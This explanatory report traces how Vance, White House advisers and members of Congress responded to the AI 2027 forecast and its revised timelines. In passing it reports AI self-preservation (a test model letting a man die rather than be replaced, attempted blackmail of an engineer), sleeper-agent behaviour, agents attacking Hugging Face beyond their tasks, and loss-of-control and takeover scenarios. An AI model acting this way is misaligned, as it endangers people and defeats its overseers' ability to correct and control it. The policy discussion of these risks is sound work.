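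He also used the word "superintelligence" in the speech, which is what Trump calls AI, as the Russian news site Infox.ru noted in *Вэнс* (2026). Vance applied the abbreviation "SI" to models that people already use, so he can't have meant superintelligence in the sense used in AI 2027.

### China

Vance told the *All-In* hosts that China was America's biggest economic competitor, and the only country whose technology industry was even "knocking on the door" of America's. If the United States regulated itself to death and China caught up, he said, Americans should blame their own leaders. He wanted to sell American products to China rather than cut it off, but to keep back the best technology because some Chinese firms steal intellectual property. He also warned that measuring America against China too closely could become "a little bit of a crutch".

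He was more combative with the conservative radio host Glenn Beck. He said America was 12 months, maybe two years, ahead of China in hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent, which he called "not very far ahead at all". He feared that if China caught up, America might never regain its edge. He said he worried about AI that helps China build better weapons, rather than the chatbots many people have in mind. He called for "full pedal to the metal", without European-style regulation.

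The Blaze's *'Full pedal to the metal'* dates that interview only to a Thursday. The article was online by February 2026, and Vance spoke as vice president, so he gave the interview at some point in the previous 13 months. It may have come before his conversation with Douthat, so it isn't evidence of a change in either direction. The position he took in it also fits both periods, since he had promised in Paris to block authoritarian regimes from acquiring dangerous AI and brought up China again when Douthat asked about a pause.

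In July 2026, Vance told Michael Knowles of the *Daily Wire*, a conservative news site, that America must remain competitive with China and also keep AI from doing social harm. Berkemeyer's *JD Vance Lays Out Post-Trump Conservative Vision In Interview With Michael Knowles* lists the harms he meant as pornography, the exploitation of children and the concentration of power in large technology companies. At Samford he said that the fear of foreign adversaries taking the lead was valid but must not overshadow the question of who benefits from AI and who controls it. This was a change of emphasis from Paris, made in a speech to a party that had just lost an election at home. He did not say that the race mattered less or that America should slow down.

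Vance told the *All-In* hosts that the leader of a small allied country had suggested an alternative to NATO, made up of countries that share American technology and weapons. He found the idea interesting but had not yet raised it with Trump. Such a group would strengthen one side of the AI race, but a verified slowdown would need the other side to take part. Vance's reported remarks after May 2025 do not propose such a slowdown.

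### Faith and the 2028 election

In September 2026, Vance told the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford, who had asked him about the end times, that he felt "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies. He said that a burial ceremony for a retired AI model made him very uncomfortable, and called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) noted that this sounded very different from his administration's support for deregulation and datacenters.

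Vance objected to people treating AI as a person and seeking advice from it that he thought they should seek elsewhere. This continues the worry about chatbots that he had described to Douthat, which owed little to AI 2027, so it does not show that he had come to share the scenario's alarm.

Faith is the best-documented influence on his later views. When Knowles asked about the thinkers behind his worldview, the conversation turned to Augustine, Thomas Aquinas, the French theorist René Girard, Leo XIII and Catholic social teaching. Vance told Knowles that the economy is a tool to serve "the dignity of the human person", and his concern about wage slavery follows naturally from that view, but not from his Paris speech. He was already a Catholic when he gave that speech, so faith alone doesn't explain why he changed his emphasis in 2026. The encyclical and the coming election help explain the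 timing.

Critics give the election more weight. In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Galbraith (2026) described Vance's stance as a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. By criticizing AI companies but opposing slowing them, a politician can appeal to voters who distrust AI and still avoid breaking with the president. That motive would explain most of what Vance said in the autumn of 2026, though he could have had it and still believed everything he said.

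### Did he mention AI 2027 again?

Vance is not known to have mentioned AI 2027 again. Neither he nor the *All-In* hosts brought it up in July 2025, though they spent much of the conversation on AI, jobs and China. Douthat did not ask about it when Vance returned to his podcast in June 2026. News reports on the Air Force Academy speech, the Knowles and Crawford interviews and the Samford speech don't mention it either. But those reports quote only a small part of what he said, so he may have referred to it without anyone reporting it.

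Even a complete record of Vance's statements would reveal little about what he thinks in private, because a vice president speaks for the president. Vance told the *All-In* hosts that people in the administration have many opinions, but "one man" makes the decisions and the others carry them out. On 14 September 2026, Trump called concerns about AI risk a "hoax" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", as Global News reported in *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026). Sunil's report of Vance's "Trojan horse" remark appeared the next day. Vance may have believed what he said, since he had said much the same in Paris, but he could hardly have said the opposite in public that week.

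Vance's remarks that depart from the administration's line are better evidence of his own views, since he has less reason to make them out of loyalty. His comments about dark energy are the best example, but he made them to a Christian podcaster, just as he praised automation to technology investors and human judgment to young officers. Some of the apparent change in his position may reflect a change of audience. In September 2026 alone, he told Americans not to be scared of AI and told Crawford's listeners that some of it felt satanic.

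His silence about AI 2027 is even weaker evidence of a change. Vance may have forgotten the scenario or decided it was wrong. He may also have still taken it seriously but seen no advantage in citing a forecast of human extinction while the president was calling such fears a hoax.

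## How did White House officials and other critics answer the forecast?

President Trump's AI advisers mostly argued against the general idea that AI would soon improve itself to superintelligence, and seldom against AI 2027 in particular. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI until mid-2026, came closest to answering the authors directly when they moved their predicted dates back in late 2025.

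### Sacks after GPT-5

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they had assumed a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, pulls far ahead of the others and quickly becomes a godlike superintelligence. His full statement, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *David Sacks is correct* (2025), doesn't mention AI 2027 or its authors. His description fits the scenario, but it also fits many older predictions about AI.

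Sacks argued that the leading models scored about the same on benchmarks and were becoming more specialized. Companies also kept overtaking one another, which he thought should not be possible in a rapid take-off. He said people still had to prompt the models, check their work and repeat the process, so he considered predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

This was a weak argument against AI 2027 because it came too early. AI 2027 places the take-off in 2027, so one would expect several companies to have similar models in August 2025 whether or not a take-off followed two years later. Sacks did acknowledge that the situation could change.

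Sacks had a stronger argument about concentrated power. He thought the most likely AI dystopia was one in which corporate and state power combined, and that having five strong American companies made this harder to bring about. AI 2027 raises the same worry in its slowdown ending, where the President and OpenBrain combine their power, though nothing suggests Sacks got the idea from it.

The blog responded favorably to GPT-5 but agreed that it counted against the more extreme scenarios, including utopian ones. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* disagreed about the technology, arguing that progress was still rapid and that OpenAI should have saved the name for a bigger model. It also warned that policymakers would now feel less urgency about preparing for transformative AI.

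### Krishnan, Kratsios and Ball

Krishnan drew that conclusion within weeks, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". This too was an attack on the general idea of imminent AGI. In September 2025 he described the race with China as a contest to get most of the world using American chips, models and applications, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

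The two positions are linked, because officials who argued about when AGI would arrive were also arguing about the purpose of the race. If AGI is far away, a country wins by selling more AI than its rival, and slowing down only loses it customers. But if AI is about to take over AI research, whether anyone can control the result matters much more than market share.

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that events seemed to be moving somewhat slower than in AI 2027, and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Marcus reported that Krishnan took note and was angry that he had been, in Marcus's words, "sold a bill of goods". Krishnan was reacting to news about the scenario itself, so this is the closest any of the three officials came to referring to it directly. He was hardly a disappointed believer, though, since he had declared imminent AGI disproven three months earlier.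 The authors had also given some warning about the date, as Astral Codex Ten announced the scenario in April 2025 under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But they had put 2027 in the title and could not expect busy officials to remember a subtitle.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, but he was criticizing international bodies, not a forecast. In testimony to a House subcommittee on 14 January 2026, he talked about removing barriers to innovation, building energy capacity and exporting American technology. The key moments of the hearing that Lima-Strong (2026) picked out in *Transcript* concerned state laws, foreign regulation, government stakes in companies and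 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, but not superintelligence.

Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy at the White House, had a closer link to the authors. In October 2024, about six months before AI 2027 came out, he and Kokotajlo published an article in *Time*, "4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development". The article shows that both men wanted AI companies to disclose more, a position that people with very different timelines can support. It is not evidence that Ball found the scenario plausible or recommended it to his colleagues.

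### How the forecast moved

The authors have published forecasts for several milestones, including two that are easy to confuse. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. AGI is a broader milestone, an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table gives each forecaster's medians.

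| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo: AGI | Lifland: AGI | Kokotajlo: Automated Coder | Lifland: Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| December 2025–January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

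The dates moved later for more than one reason. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 in July 2025 partly because the group had corrected its forecasting model. An outside critic had reviewed the model's code, and the authors conceded some of the mistakes he found. Lifland moved his forecast later again in November, based on early results from a new model. The group published that model at the end of December.

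Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier because AI coding had improved faster than the group's members expected. They relied mainly on a measure from METR, an independent evaluator, of how long a coding task AI can complete, based on the time a skilled human would need. They had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

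Kokotajlo also relaxed his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had assumed it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human three years, but he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so if the doubling time held steady at four months, this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months. A skeptic could fairly question this change, which rests on his judgment of one model and has less support than the faster doubling time.

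On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo (2026) forecast a third milestone in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance of AI companies automating the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. That process includes deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, as well as coding, but automating it is not the same as reaching AGI. Because this milestone also differs from the Automated Coder, for which his median was mid-2028, the later date does not show another delay. It is, however, about a year later than in the AI 2027 story, where AI takes over the research during 2027.

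### What people made of the revisions

In January 2026, many news outlets reported the first revision as a delay to the predicted catastrophe. A Guardian story, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, described Kokotajlo as having rolled back his timeline for AI doom. The AI Futures Project published a correction of the coverage that also named the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post. Some of these outlets implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one, or mistook Lifland's settings in the new model for Kokotajlo's view.

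The mix-up made the delay look longer than it was. Kokotajlo's new median forecast for AGI, December 2030, is three to four years after 2027, but his old median was 2028, so he had moved it by two to three years. The authors admitted that they had not reported their old medians very prominently, which is a large part of why journalists got this wrong.

Marcus made the most political use of the revision. He wrote that the country had built its "entire national policy (such as it is)" on the idea that AGI was near, and that it was not coming in Trump's second term. He also claimed that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. But Kokotajlo's estimate of "around 2030, lots of uncertainty" implies roughly even odds of AGI this decade, and by April 2026 his median was 2029 again. Marcus's claim about policy is even harder to defend, because the two White House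 advisers most closely associated with AI had dismissed imminent AGI in August 2025 and were pushing for deregulation and exports, which can be justified without superintelligence.

Krishnan and Sacks are not known to have responded when the forecast's dates moved earlier again in April 2026. Coverage of the revision included Smith's *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*, an article labeled "AI-Generated" on a small news site. By early May, Sacks had left his post as AI czar for a seat on the president's council of science and technology advisers, and Krishnan announced in June that he would leave at the end of the month, as reported in Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

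By then the administration was more worried about AI, mainly because of a particular model rather than a forecast about 2028 or 2030. Platformer attributed the administration's change of tone to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at breaking into software that officials considered reviewing new models before their release.

### Was it too fast?

Later events have weakened the strongest form of the objection about speed. Krishnan called imminent AGI disproven on the evidence of one product launch, 19 months before even the superhuman coder was due in the scenario. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September 2026 OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the industry would slow down. That month Kokotajlo told senators that AI was writing almost all the code at companies such as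 OpenAI and Anthropic.

He also described an incident in which about a thousand AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they knew this was outside their assigned tasks. Sacks had written in 2025 that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, but policymakers can no longer safely assume that.

Marcus objected in 2025 that AI 2027 was "a work of fiction, not a work of science", and that the future would almost certainly not go exactly as described. The AI Futures Project would agree with the second point, since it wrote when it published the scenario that "much of this is guesswork". Errors in the scenario's details are no reason to reject its main claim, that AI will take over AI research within a few years.

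Researchers who advise Washington now treat that claim as a serious possibility. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on it, and the resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), lists Thomas Larsen of AI 2027 among the contributors. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Washington think tank IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but thought it less clear how much this would speed up AI.

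That last point leaves room for a narrower version of Sacks's doubt. AI 2027 depends on automation speeding up algorithmic progress about 50-fold by September 2027. Automated research could arrive on schedule but give a much smaller boost, for instance because experiments still need computing power, and the forecast would then fail at its most important step. Even so, the defense press has moved towards the faster view. In November 2026, Defense One reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

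### Does the alarm serve somebody's interests?

Sacks has also questioned the motives of people who warn about AI. He spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" and of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies get rules written for their own benefit, usually to keep out competitors. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could lose America the AI race (Fortune, 2026). In September he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He did not name AI 2027 in any of these remarks.

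Marcus suspected a different benefit. He called the scenario practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise more money if investors believe AGI is near. Both men could be right about the companies. But Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence in it, and his nonprofit doesn't sell AI. The accusation is a reason to check the evidence, but the forecast could be correct even if it benefits someone.

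In his testimony, Kokotajlo answered the charge of regulatory capture by proposing a test. He said that if companies really slow down, a graph of progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI will bend downwards, and people will be able to tell that the charge is wrong. This is a good way to catch companies that only talk about slowing down, but it is less good at detecting capture, because a rule could slow the two leaders and still protect them from smaller rivals. It also can't help a senator decide beforehand whether to vote for the rule.

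Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained of "alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Asked about executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." This criticism has some force against the heads of AI companies, whom he was talking about, but it does not fit Kokotajlo, who had just given the Senate two proposals. It also does not address Kokotajlo's argument that government has to step in because the companies are racing each other and have not meaningfully slowed down. Bessent had discussed rogue AI agents with China's vice premier in September, so he was not dismissing the danger itself.

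### How slowly does technology spread?

Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert who helped write the International AI Safety Report, made a better objection. He told the Guardian that AI would need many more practical skills for something like AI 2027 to happen, and that people were starting to notice the "enormous inertia in the real world". Companies take years to adopt new tools. Douthat had raised much the same point in his interview with Kokotajlo, who replied that governments would remove the obstacles.

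That reply depends on politics, and officials may not behave as he expects. AI 2027 offers a stronger one. In its scenario, AI first transforms AI research, which happens on computers inside a few companies that are eager to use AI. That research can therefore speed up while most offices and factories carry on as before.

Events in 2026 fit that pattern fairly well. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at work as a result. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still thinks it naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work, but he expects superintelligence by 2030. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt AI 2027's schedule for the loss of most jobs and its rapid build-up of robots and factories, but not to doubt that AI companies could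 automate their own research first.

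## Which members of Congress and their staff have referred to it?

No member of Congress is confirmed to have named AI 2027, though members of both parties have talked about superintelligence, automated AI research and loss of control since it came out. The strongest link is Kokotajlo's testimony in September 2026 to a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley and Andy Kim. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) lists Vance, AI researchers and the media as the scenario's audience, but not Congress. A member may still have cited it on a podcast, on social media or in their district, where a passing mention could easily go unnoticed.

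| Who | Date | Words or action | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sens. Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) and Andy Kim (D-N.J.) | 30 September 2026 | Kokotajlo testified to their subcommittee | Direct contact with an author |
| Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi (D-Ill.) | 25 June 2025 | Warned of "a rogue AI army" | Shared concern, no reference |
| Rep. Nathaniel Moran (R-Tex.) | 25 June 2025 | AI will soon "conduct its own research and development" | Shared concern, no reference |
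| Rep. Jill Tokuda (D-Haw.) | 25 June 2025 | Asked whether any country could lose control of its AI | Shared concern, no reference |
| Rep. Nancy Mace (R-S.C.) | 17 September 2025 | Asked when AI would be "creating its own AI" | Shared concern, no reference |
| Rep. Eric Burlison (R-Mo.) | 17 September 2025 | Quoted an old prediction of an "intelligence explosion" | Shared concern, no reference |
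| Rep. Eli Crane (R-Ariz.) | 16 April 2026 | Asked whether we are "engineering our own destruction" | Shared concern, no reference |
| Rep. Maxwell Frost (D-Fla.) | 16 April 2026 | In ten years "the house is on fire" | Shared concern, no reference |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) | 20 February 2026 | Wanted to "slow this thing down" | Shared concern, no known reference |
| Unnamed congressional staffers | Undated | Played the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise | Second-hand report |

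### The House hearing on China

The most likely place to find a reference is a hearing that the House Select Committee on China held on 25 June 2025, twelve weeks after AI 2027 came out and five weeks after Vance's interview. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thought it was the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held. Mowshowitz himself heard mostly rhetoric about democratic AI and the need to win, along with some excellent questions. The title of Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* is closer to Wildeford's view.

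But nobody at the hearing named AI 2027, Kokotajlo or the AI Futures Project, according to the full transcript (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). The transcript covers only spoken remarks, so a citation could still appear in the witnesses' written statements or in the written answers that some members requested.

Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, brought up rogue AI in his opening statement, after showing a therapy chatbot approving of a teenager's wish to get rid of his parents and a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. He played a clip that he said came from *The Matrix*, in which the last humans fight an army of AIs that nobody controls. Mowshowitz complained that the clip wasn't from *The Matrix*.

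Krishnamoorthi then turned immediately to China, which he said was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. He expected this to lead to surveillance and suppression of Americans. But Beijing would have little ability to use an AI army for that if the army had escaped human control. Vance had made a similar shift in his interview with Douthat a month earlier.

Krishnamoorthi said that nobody should release an AI, American or Chinese, until we know it is safe. He was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. Mowshowitz liked the aim but pointed out that nobody has any idea how to ensure either. OpenBrain has the same problem with Agent-4 in AI 2027.

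Mark Beall, one of the three witnesses, had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and ran government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He told the members that the United States was in two races with China. One was the familiar contest for commercial, military and diplomatic advantage, which he wanted America to win. The other was the race to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of the result. In his written statement, Beall (2025) said that the second race gets less attention because it has no precedent.

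Beall asked Congress for a classified program to test AI systems for the risk of losing control of them. If uncontrollable AI seemed imminent, he also wanted narrow talks with China about safeguards, provided the two sides could find ways to verify them. Such talks would be a step towards a verified slowdown, though he proposed only the talks and accompanied the proposal with assurances that America would outcompete China.

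Tokuda came closest to the plot of AI 2027. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether any country's loss of control, including America's, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. In the race ending, the United States and China both lose control of their AIs, which then make a deal with each other. Tokuda had spent most of her five minutes on agency budgets and who should pay for power grids, so she had to ask for the answers in writing.

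Moran, who spoke next, said he understood that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, and might solve problems in ways that people can't always control. He asked how the United States could best harness automated AI research while making sure that Chinese systems did not develop the same ability. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, replied that you wouldn't want an AI to design its own successor if it very occasionally tries to blackmail you. In AI 2027, Agent-4 designs its own successor, with disastrous results.

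Moran also asked which red line China must not cross. Beall said the danger starts once an AI can build its own successors. That line applies to any country, but Moran said he absolutely agreed and took it as a line for China. He compared the moment to when America established itself as a superpower, and said again that the country had to win the race. Moran had accepted the central premise of AI 2027 and drawn the same conclusion from it as the President's advisers do in the story.

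Other members drew that conclusion too. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the country to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He argued that whoever reached superintelligence first would probably be the superpower of the century, which assumes the winner can control what it has built. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues, then asked whether too much attention to safety would slow America down. The third witness, the defense strategist Thomas Mahnken, said it absolutely could.

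### Where the members' ideas came from

Several of the members who worried about rogue AI mentioned where they got the idea, and they repeatedly cited Anthropic. Krishnamoorthi described an Anthropic experiment in which an AI let a man named Kyle die rather than be replaced by another model. He had met Clark before the hearing, and he also cited a news report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI.

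Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read in Clark's newsletter that Claude tried to blackmail an engineer in a test. He asked whether a Chinese AI could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that Anthropic had produced such "sleeper agents" in its research, and that a team would need about a month to check a single model for one. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better." Tokuda said Beall's testimony had made clear that superintelligence was an existential threat.

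The transcript also contains several mentions of the year 2027 that could be mistaken for references to the scenario. Clark told the committee that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be built by late 2026 or early 2027, and that the industry would need 50 gigawatts of power by 2027. The late 2026 or early 2027 date was Anthropic's own estimate, which the company had given the White House in March 2025, before AI 2027 appeared.

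Moran is the exception, because he introduced his point about automated research with "It is my understanding" and gave no source. He might have read AI 2027, but he might equally have got the idea from his staff, a briefing or one of the AI companies, which were discussing it openly. If the scenario influenced anything said that morning, it was most likely Moran's question, but his wording is not enough to tell whether it did.

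Beall or Clark could also have read AI 2027 and passed its ideas on to the members, but neither needed it as a source. Clark had worked on AI policy at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic, and Beall had co-founded Gladstone AI, a company concerned with the security of the most advanced models.

### Later discussions in the House

Nobody mentioned AI 2027 at a House Oversight subcommittee's hearing on the future of AI on 17 September 2025 either, according to the full transcript, *Shaping Tomorrow* (House Oversight Committee, 2025). Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, presented much of the scenario's argument without mentioning it. He said that AI was beginning to help build its own successors, and that the leading models would improve in a sudden leap once AI surpassed the best human researchers at AI research. He was unsure how far this would go,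 because shortages of computing power, data and energy could still limit it.

Hammond supported his view with METR's measurements, which AI 2027 also uses. His date came from Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI by 2029, which he had read as a boy. He thought current trends suggested that Kurzweil was right. He also repeated Anthropic's forecast, which Clark had presented at an earlier House hearing in June.

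Mace, who chaired the subcommittee, asked Hammond what it would take for AI to create its own AI, and what worried him most about it. He answered that people might lose control, either of the AIs themselves or of how widely powerful AI spreads. Mace treated this as a concern about hacking, and mentioned power grids and medical records. She took her own dates from Elon Musk, who had predicted a "singularity" as early as 2026, and from people in technology who had told her it was a thousand or two thousand days away.

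At a hearing, Hammond called 2026 "a pretty aggressive expectation" and said he expected something like the singularity within the decade. A few minutes later John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, misstated this forecast, telling Hammond that he had predicted it for 2026. A member who misremembers a forecast this badly could have come across AI 2027 and be unable to say so, or could attribute to it a prediction it doesn't contain.

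Burlison began his questions with a long quotation from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine smarter than any human could design even better ones. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. AI 2027 applies the same logic to automated AI research, but the idea has been in print for sixty years, so Burlison could have come across it elsewhere.

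Burlison quoted Good and then compared AI to the tractor. Almost everybody's great-great-grandparents farmed, he said, and machinery freed people for other work by multiplying what one person could do. He concluded that AI would still need the individual at the core. But Good had called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, and such a machine wouldn't obviously need anyone at its core. Burlison's view of work is much like the one Vance illustrated with bank tellers.

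The tone in the same part of Congress was darker by the spring of 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a House Oversight roundtable on 16 April. Crane, a former Navy SEAL, asked the experts there whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI was going to kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research. Min, a California Democrat, feared a revolution if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on his constituents.

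At the hearing seven months earlier, Crane had asked about trade schools, Russian and Chinese bots, calculators in classrooms and chips from Taiwan. He had called job losses one of his biggest concerns, and had not asked about human extinction. He asked his new question shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that many members at the roundtable openly worried about. Mythos is therefore a likelier reason for the change than AI 2027, which had been online for a year.

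Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, expected AI to bring cures for diseases and economic growth, but had no faith that Congress would put sensible safeguards in place. He imagined the house on fire in ten years. AI 2027 puts the crisis two years away, so if Frost had read it, he had not adopted its timeline. Beall, also at the roundtable, warned that America could lose its lead in AI if Congress did not deal with the main national security concerns.

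### Whom Bernie Sanders listened to

Sanders has warned about AI more persistently than most of his colleagues and has named many of the people he learned from. It is not established that he has met anyone on the AI 2027 team or cited their work.

In July 2025, the month after the House hearing on China, he said that some very knowledgeable people feared humans would not be able to control AI. He said he had talked to one of them that day but did not name the person. In December he told CNN that Congress had failed to grapple with the upheaval AI could cause. According to The Washington Times (2025), he talked mainly about workers and the billionaires behind the technology, but noted that some experts thought AI could soon surpass human intelligence.

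VTDigger (2026) reported that he went to California in February 2026 to discuss AI with industry leaders, focusing on its effects on working people. At Stanford that Friday, he said that Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the speed and scale of what was coming, and he wanted urgent action to slow it down. According to Gambino's *‘Slow this thing down’*, he spoke after a series of meetings, alongside Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who had also attended the House hearing on China. The two men declined to name the executives they had met.

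Those unnamed meetings are the largest gap in the record. The AI Futures Project is based in Berkeley, so Sanders could easily have met Kokotajlo that week, but nothing in these accounts shows that he did. The trip may have made Sanders more alarmed, but he had already raised the possibility of people losing control of AI seven months earlier.

Sanders certainly spoke with Jeffrey Ladish, an expert who runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that Ladish had recently appeared with Sanders in a viral video about the threat of superhuman AI. Ladish belongs to a group in AI safety that is trying to persuade the public, partly by sponsoring social media posts and working with YouTube stars such as Hank Green. The group shares many of the worries in AI 2027 and can reach a senator without relying on the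 scenario.

Sanders held his own public discussion on 29 April 2026 with four scientists and policy scholars. The newsletter Pekingnology listed them as Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The guests in China joined online. During the discussion, which lasted about 75 minutes, Sanders told the audience that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

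The guests argued that advanced AI should not be just another front in the competition between the two countries. Treasury Secretary Bessent argued instead that the real threat to safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Responsible Statecraft slightly overstated the case when it called Sanders the only prominent politician then asking for serious international cooperation on the risk. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, had told the House hearing in June 2025 that the world needed something like a Geneva Convention for AI, though he mainly wanted it to restrain America's adversaries and insisted that America had to win first.

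Sanders had at least begun to look into whether China would pause too, a question Vance left unanswered in May 2025. Xue and Zeng could tell him what Chinese experts think, but neither could commit Beijing to anything. AI 2027 would have been useful to Sanders because in both of its endings the Chinese government wants a mutual slowdown.

In June 2026 the Associated Press reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had sought out Bernie Sanders for a private talk about public ownership of AI. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) called the overture perhaps surprising in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting*.

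Sanders planned a private briefing for senators of both parties, to be held on 16 September 2026. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Tegmark, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. None of the three wrote AI 2027. Whether the briefing took place is unconfirmed, and because it was to be private, a speaker could have recommended the scenario to senators without the public knowing.

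Tegmark and Hinton had been giving such warnings for years. Tegmark helped organize a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, and Hinton left Google two months later to speak freely about the dangers. Sanders could have learned nearly everything he says about superintelligence from the two of them. His position would make sense even if Kokotajlo had never written AI 2027, though some of his guests may well think highly of it.

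### The alarm of September 2026

Sanders tends to cite past events when he argues for a halt. In a letter to Altman and two other chief executives on 10 August 2026, Sanders (2026) first cited the news that AI had been used to create new viruses, then OpenAI's loss of control of a model the previous month. On 3 September, he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, again referred to a frightening new story nearly every day.

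The following week, people at Anthropic, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned, warned publicly that AI could end humanity. Another, Samuel Marks, said that AI developers kept going partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believed they were racing against less responsible companies. Common Dreams reported that Sanders cited Coxon's statement and said that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger. Sanders had announced his bill before Coxon's warning, which he used to support his existing position.

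The warnings seem to have shocked others in Congress more. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) attributed the alarm to the Anthropic employees, and one House Democrat told him that Congress should act "with urgency". In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. But six days later, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone.

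The insiders' argument about racing is very close to the one in AI 2027, and Kokotajlo, a former insider himself, had been making it in public for more than a year. But a resignation is news, and it comes with a new admission from a company that sells AI. A politician who cites AI 2027 has to defend a forecast, and its authors no longer treat the year in its title as their best guess. That may be why members with similar views don't mention AI 2027, though none of them has said so.

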